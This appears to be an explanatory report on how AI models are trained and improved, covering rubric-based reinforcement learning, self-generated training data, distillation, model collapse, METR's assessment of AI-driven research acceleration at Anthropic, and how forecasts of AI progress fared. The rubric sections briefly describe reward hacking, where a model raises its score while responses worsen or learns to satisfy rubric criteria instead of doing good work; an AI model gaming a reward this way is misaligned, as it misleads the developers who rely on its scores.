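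A scorer's mistakes do the most damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 2% are, and training will mostly reinforce wrong answers. A model with a 0.1% success rate can therefore start learning only if the scorer almost never accepts a wrong answer. This helps explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and test suites can score answers, a pattern Karpathy also noticed.

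### Work that is slow or hard to check

Most tasks have no answer key, so many researchers have tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. A second model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the judgments into a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version, in which good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward is the total weight of the good features present and the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

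Suppose a medical question has three criteria: naming the likely cause (+5), saying when to see a doctor (+3) and inventing a source (−2). A response that names the cause and invents no source but doesn't say when to see a doctor scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Partial scores can differ within a group of responses even when none is perfect, so the model can learn from tasks on which a pass-or-fail reward would fail every response. Oddly, an empty response scores 0.2 because it doesn't invent a source.

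*RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to agent safety, reports that work in 2025 used them for medical and scientific reasoning, following detailed instructions and complex conversations. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers worked better than either alone.

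Reinforcement learning produces real but often modest gains. In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026) on 402 requests with detailed instructions, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 after three passes through the data, then declined over the next two. The decline looks more like unstable training than reward hacking, which would have kept the score rising while the responses got worse. On a separate test of instruction following, the model did at least as well as it had before training on eight of nine kinds of instruction.

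*Search2Skill* (2026) used rubrics to train an agent that searches for information and turns it into reusable skills. Averaged across several typical faults, such as failing to search when necessary, the share of questions on which the agent showed a given fault fell from 25.3% to 11.9%. However, a model identified the faults, so the result depends partly on the same kind of judgment used in training.

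A rubric works best when experts can say in advance what a good response contains and a judge can find it in the text. Both are possible for many medical questions but much harder for a new research idea, which may be valuable for a reason nobody thought to list. METR staff were judging this kind of work when they found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

Some results also take too long to arrive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts in roughly 650 successive batches. If scoring each batch had taken a day, the run would have lasted almost two years, and if it had taken a month, 54 years. Scoring more attempts at once would not remove the wait between batches. A developer can score a research plan immediately with a rubric, for example by checking that it includes a control group. But the model then learns to write plans that meet the rubric's criteria, which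 may not be the plans that lead to discoveries.

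## How models' outputs become training data for later models

Reinforcement learning uses a model's attempts to improve that same model. A developer can also save successful attempts as text and use them to train other models, including ones it has not yet designed. An answer that was too slow or expensive to produce for customers can still improve a later model's answers.

### Generating attempts and keeping the good ones

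A developer has a model attempt many problems, checks the results, keeps those that pass and trains a model on them. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model, which can solve some problems that its predecessor could not.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on its own reasoning. The researchers gave it ten worked examples and 9,741 multiple-choice questions on common sense, with answers but no explanations. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question before answering. The researchers kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right, trained the original GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to generate the next round. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 36.6% for GPT-J when given only a few examples and 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. A model 30 times as large scored 73.0%.

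The process stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining problems, just as reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt in a group fails. Zelikman and colleagues avoided this by showing the model the right answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and leaving the hint out of the training data. At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with numbers of up to five digits right.

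Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Models trained on their own checked solutions improved much more than models trained on solutions written by people. They also solved more problems than before this training when given several attempts at each, unlike many of the models in Yue and colleagues' study. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. When the researchers also showed the model the answers, it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

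Training on kept attempts is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The practical difference from other forms is that Singh and colleagues collected a whole batch of attempts before training on any of them. This takes less compute with very large models and leaves the developer with a file of reusable solutions.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used it to pass on what R1 had learned. According to the company's paper, it assembled about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them, without any reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek had sampled several answers and kept correct ones.

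One of the models distilled from R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 updates, and it scored 47.0%. Imitating R1 therefore produced a score 1.09 log-odds units higher than reinforcement learning did. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score. Someone who had tested these small models in 2024 could hardly have predicted such scores, because the improvement came from imitating a model that did not yet exist.

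Distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment on a model with eight billion weights that initially scored 55.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. In distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave each token. This raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% and took about 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which Alibaba had to train only once.

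Other developers use the method routinely. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, from December 2025, describes training a specialist model for each of several fields with reinforcement learning, then using the specialists' outputs to train one general model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes inventing tasks for thousands of software tools, having agents attempt them in simulation, and keeping the attempts that a judge model approved. The leading American companies publish much less, but they guard their models' outputs. When OpenAI introduced o1, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

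### A model worth more as a teacher than as a product

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong that much of the point of a model like o1 is "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Every problem that o1 solves can become a training example for o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the steps that remain. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold o1-pro, the most expensive version, when it could have used the computation to train o3.

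A model that rarely solves a problem can still produce useful training data for the next model. Suppose it solves a hard problem 5% of the time and each attempt costs $1. A customer would have to check 20 answers and pay $20 on average to find a solution, so the model is nearly useless to them. A developer with an automatic checker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, with a 99.4% chance of finding a solution within 100 attempts. Collecting solutions to 100,000 such problems at an average of $20 each costs $2 million. Spread over a billion answers from the next model, that is a fifth of a cent per answer.

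The customer would judge the first model accurately, since it fails 19 times out of 20. But the customer can't see the file of 100,000 solutions, or how much a model trained on it will improve.

Branwen had no inside information, and one of the comment's examples is doubtful. It suggested that Anthropic had kept a large Opus model private and distilled it into a smaller Sonnet model. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model. Meta provided a clearer example in April 2025 when it released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained using the larger Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher. Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion weights, was still in training.

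Something similar may have happened with Claude Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate lines for its model families. The cheaper Opus models were gaining 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models 27 to 29. Opus can't keep gaining faster for long without overtaking Mythos, and dprkay suggests that it is catching up because Anthropic can now distil from Mythos. This is a guess based on a few points on a chart, and dprkay considers it only a partial explanation because Opus 5.5 already scores close to the Mythos line.

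### When the checker makes mistakes

As with the scorers used in reinforcement learning, a checker's mistakes do the most damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a fraction p of its problems, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones. Then:

share of kept answers that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that solves 20% of its problems produces training data that is about 7% wrong. For a model that solves only 1%, about 66% of the data is wrong, because the model gives 99 wrong answers for every correct one and the checker accepts about two of those 99.

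| Model's success rate | Wrong share, checker accepts 2% of bad answers | Wrong share, checker accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 28% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 66% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 50% |

An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose a model solves the easier half of its problems 39% of the time and the harder half 1% of the time, which is 20% overall. About 7% of the kept answers are still wrong, but nearly all the kept answers come from the easier half. If the developer keeps equal numbers from each half so that the next model learns more from hard problems, the wrong share rises to about 35%, because the answers to hard problems, which could teach the next model most, are the least reliable.

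The next model can improve even when it is trained on bad data. In the extreme case where it reproduced the kept answers exactly, its true success rate on the hard problems would rise from 1% to 34%. But the checker would accept all its answers, because the model's only errors would be ones the checker misses. The developer would therefore measure a success rate of 100%, and repeating the process would bring no further improvement.

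A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each accept 2% of wrong answers would together accept only 0.04%, which reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong on the hard problems from 66% to 4%. But two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and using both would then be little better than using one.

Checking only the final answer also lets through explanations with unsound reasoning. The questions that Zelikman and colleagues used had five options, so a guess would be right a fifth of the time. If a model reasoned soundly on 40% of such questions and guessed on the rest, about 23% of the explanations that passed would be unsound. A proof checker avoids this problem in mathematics, but for an essay or a business plan, a developer usually has only another model's rating.

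### The dispute over model collapse

Some researchers have warned that models trained on other models' text will deteriorate. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

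When language models are trained on earlier models' output, rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the phrases a model writes, a sample of 1,000 phrases will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the phrase. Each generation also adds its own errors, which the next generation learns as part of the language. In one experiment, performance declined only slightly when 10% of the original text was kept in every generation's training data.

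Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, they could work out the result exactly. Compared with a model trained on real data alone, the error after n generations is:

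replacing: n times as large

accumulating: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times as large

After ten generations, replacing the data makes the error ten times as large, while accumulating it makes the error 1.55 times as large, and never more than 1.65 times however many generations follow. Accumulating limits the error because the new errors in generation n affect only 1/n of the accumulated data, so their contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/n². Experiments with small language models, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

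The two papers agree about what happens when developers discard real text, but differ over how likely developers are to do so. Gerstgrasser and colleagues have the better case, since companies keep their old datasets. Their result has limits, however, because the training set grows with every generation, and by the tenth only a tenth of it is real. The error is also still 1.55 times as large as with real data alone.

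Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse". A 2025 position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term in the research literature. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), use it for a case in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. That is a serious problem, but it is very different from a model's output degenerating into irrelevant text about jackrabbits.

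Neither side's main experiments included a checker. A checker adds outside information about which attempts are right, whereas unchecked text contains only what the model already produces, including its errors. Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even imperfect checkers could prevent deterioration on two tasks, one in mathematics and one in news summarisation. The collapse results are therefore a poor guide to methods like STaR, which use a checker, though they still apply to wrong answers that the checker misses.

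Pretraining text usually has no answer to check, so developers often have a model rewrite real documents instead of inventing new ones. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare these approaches. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Invented textbooks did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns predicted by research on model collapse. Rewriting models with more than about eight billion weights did not necessarily produce better data, so an expensive model may be less valuable for rewriting than for solving hard problems.

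Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report compares training a model on the same passages repeated ten times with training it on ten different rewritings of them, each used once. The model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after training on the repeated passages and 28.9% after training on the rewritings. It presumably learned the facts better from the rewritings because it could not simply memorise the wording.

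DatologyAI reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its synthetic data could train models up to 7.7 times as fast as open web data, though the company sells this kind of service. These studies show that synthetic text can extend a limited supply of human writing, which bears on predictions that progress will stop when that supply runs out. But they look at only one round of generation and training, so they don't show what would happen over repeated rounds.

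### Models that help with AI research

Models can also help build their successors by writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. The developer benefits from this work even if none of the models' outputs become training data.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests whether models choose experiments well. A model designs experiments and draws conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent always runs the experiments, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models would have matched the best expert attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

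This is a strong result on a skill that many people expected only humans to have for longer. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the test gives models the research question. Designing a new evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and models did badly at that in METR's November update.

The clearest change inside companies is in the amount of code they produce. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote much of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if each line is as useful as before, a researcher's effective output has more than doubled under every economic model Kwa tried. That is a strong assumption, since models may write longer code than people do, and some of Kwa's colleagues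 disagree with the conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect on the pace of progress directly. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

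The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speedup in AECI scores since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. But other reasonable choices of analysis give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

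METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting they might soon.

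Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted information that it said could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

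METR's access revealed information missing from the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

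The unreleased models' internal scores also changed the shape of the chart, making it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. Some close observers had expected a much smaller speedup, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

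### Other readings of the same chart

The scores may still reflect both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted them quite well. If that is right, the underlying acceleration for much of 2026 was well below the 1.9 that METR estimated with a single change of slope. dprkay also notes that Anthropic had been hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named as a major cause. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

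nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic may simply have gone through, in late 2025, the speedup that OpenAI had with its first reasoning models in 2024. If reasoning models explain the first change and AI assistance explains the second, we might expect the best scores in the industry to have sped up twice and now to be rising four times as fast as originally. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones supports the first half of this account.

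This reading explains why the change began at Anthropic when it did, and METR partly agrees, since METR allows for other causes in late 2025. The reading less clearly explains why progress has stayed fast. A late start with reinforcement learning should lead to catching up, but Anthropic has since taken the lead. METR saw evidence on this point that outsiders cannot assess. A useful test would be whether other companies speed up a second time as they come to rely on similar research agents.

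Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress sped up but disputes how much of it METR should credit to AI. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training models, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Greenblatt:

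rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. AI arguably also caused the increase in computation, by making it worth buying. Even so, an acceleration that depends on chips is easier to slow down or regulate than one that depends on software alone, because chips are expensive and take time to install.

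The same question affects how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress comes from both better methods and more training computation. If the two used to contribute equally and computation is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding better methods, and the computation for experiments stays the same, researchers must then work nine times as fast (3²).

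Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. The estimate rises to about ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. This agreement offers limited reassurance because developers badly misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 trial. If computation for experiments had grown as fast as labour, as Tadepalli suggests, a threefold increase in each would be enough, instead of the ninefold increase in labour.

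### Whether the process can sustain itself

Cotra worries most that the acceleration will compound. If better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers produce better models sooner, each round could be shorter than the last. If so, a simple extrapolation of METR's result would imply superintelligence within a year. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

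Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against this. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Two of the main reasons are that each further advance takes more work than the last, and that even keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, as in the comparison of benchmark and internal time horizons.

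Suppose each point of improvement in a model leads, through better research, to k further points. Ten points of progress from people and chips would then produce 10k more, then 10k², and so on. If k is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total is 10/(1 − k). At a k of 1 or more, the total has no limit. If the feedback needs to be five to ten times as strong to reach a k of 1, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would be speeding up progress enough to raise the total from 10 points to between 11.1 and 12.5.

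Naam published the essay almost six weeks before METR's assessment and argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's result is evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic, but it weakens his larger argument less. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of every 2 points of current progress. In the simple model, that gives a k of 0.4, at least twice Naam's figure but well below 1. If AI caused less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli argues, k is below 0.25. Naam's model is more detailed, so his figure is only roughly comparable to these.

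The calculation also assumes that k stays the same, the assumption Cotra would dispute. Models can speed up only part of the work while they need people to direct them. If they could run a whole research project, they would remove much of the remaining delay. The "signs of life" that Anthropic's researchers described concern that change. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion. Anthropic redacted some of the data that would help most.

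## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check the forecasts. Those of benchmark scores, mathematical results and company revenue were mostly too low. Those of public concern about AI were too high. People who expected little change in GDP and employment have so far been right.

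### Two early tests

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. By the following summer the best MATH score was far above the median forecast. Planned Obsolescence later concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts too.

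The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on AI and many other subjects from 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

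| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about three in 100,000 that all of them would happen. But one unexpectedly good generation of models could produce all four, so the table is better read as showing one large surprise than four.

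The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underrate all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, for which such rules work well.

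### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first round, in summer 2025, they predicted the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Each person gave a median and a range they thought had an even chance of containing the result.

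| By the end of | Experts' median | Typical expert's range | Public's median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% | – |

The forecasts for 2025 were low but reasonable, because the result fell just inside the typical expert's range. The forecasts for later years were much too low. By September 2026 the best score was above the top of the typical range for 2030, and only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

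Todd, who joined the panel that August, recalls predicting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Todd may have meant 2025 instead of 2026, because Murphy and colleagues asked only about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% is very close to the experts' median for 2025. If so, the forecast was about nine points too low instead of more than 60. Todd's forecast for 2030 was far better than most, although AI nearly reached 97% more than four years early.

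The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest horizon METR had published was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median but below the other two. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, when Anthropic announced the model.

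The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months for the rest of 2026. METR had originally estimated that rate, but by then there was good evidence of a faster one. Doubling every four months would have given a horizon of 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six.

The experts also gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Even if that estimate is three times too high, models passed eight hours within months of the survey.

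### Fifteen programming problems

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, look worse than they were. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently reaching the 2030 forecast within a few weeks.

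A reader pointed out beneath the post that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. At the time of the question, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 62%, so that result alone doesn't show that a forecast of 14% misjudged what models could do. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. That would put the true rate at 27% or more, so the experts' forecast was probably too low.

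Luck also tends to raise the answer to questions about the best score by any model. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 14%, and luck affects each one independently. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them solves four or more of the 15 problems, a score of at least 27%. A forecaster who correctly put the models' ability at 14% would then seem to have underestimated it by about half. Luck matters much less on a benchmark with hundreds of problems, like FrontierMath.

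### Todd's review of 18 months

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd. It concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For three of five formal forecasts by Todd, the outcome was within the predicted interval or on course to be. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. A March 2025 article described what continued progress would mean by the end of 2026. Todd judges that about three of its statements are on track and that three or four predicted too little progress.

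Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Unlike test scores, revenue reflects customers' decisions that the models were worth paying for. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may be too high.

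*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a series of essays from 2024 that had predicted very rapid progress. It found that AI revenue was well below the figure of about $100 billion a year that the essays had sketched. The highest estimate it cited was $60 billion. The scorecard used figures from the spring of 2026, and grades for revenue forecasts go out of date quickly.

### A Millennium Prize problem 28 years early

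The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published its system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

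The survey belongs to a series that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that in the previous edition, from 2023, the median forecast for the same milestone was 27 years away, or about 2050. In the year before AI began to solve such problems, the researchers' median forecast for this milestone shifted to a date about four years later. Between 2022 and 2023, however, forecasts had moved earlier for most of the tasks that could be compared.

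Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about this and about which researchers choose to reply. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The second date is hard to defend if the first is right. Even so, wording could not plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 2054 and 2026.

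LEAP's experts came closer. In August and September 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years to the end of 2040, that would be about a 4% chance in the first twelve months. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and now calls that forecast "woefully off". Events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, but Todd also names a specific mistake, which was to expect a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

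A few people did expect it. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with predicting in July 2025 that AI would soon do such mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery, describes an earlier prediction by the computer scientist Christian Szegedy. In 2020 Szegedy noted that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and reasoned that they should pass people at proving theorems by 2030. Listeners took this for a joke, but according to the paper it now seems conservative. His method is still a poor model for other forecasts, because a forecaster can get almost any prediction by choosing which two points to draw a line through.

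### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

AI Digest's survey, which included the accurate FrontierMath forecast for 2025, also asked other questions. Its 421 participants followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
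|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

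These forecasters did not consistently underestimate benchmark scores, and their forecast for software repair was seven points too high. For FrontierMath, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24%, announced in December 2024, was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later forecasts were much higher, and the final median of 40% was accurate partly because many participants had already seen o3's score, the year's biggest surprise.

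Older forecasts have also held up. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would pass 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall, even though the press was treating ChatGPT as a shock.

Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies are the main group to have been too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Some of their claims were much further off, such as Elon Musk's view in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei's forecasts, which appear with Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*, are harder to score. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in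 an hour's conversation, which has arguably come true. In early 2025 Amodei expected the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Nobody can grade that forecast until 2030. Todd's rule doesn't help much, since tripling the time from early 2025 to the end of 2027 gives a date in 2033.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check because its scenario gives dates. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's later estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in its February estimate. If that pace held, an event the scenario places after two years would come after 27 to 34 months. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic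 was earning about $65 billion.

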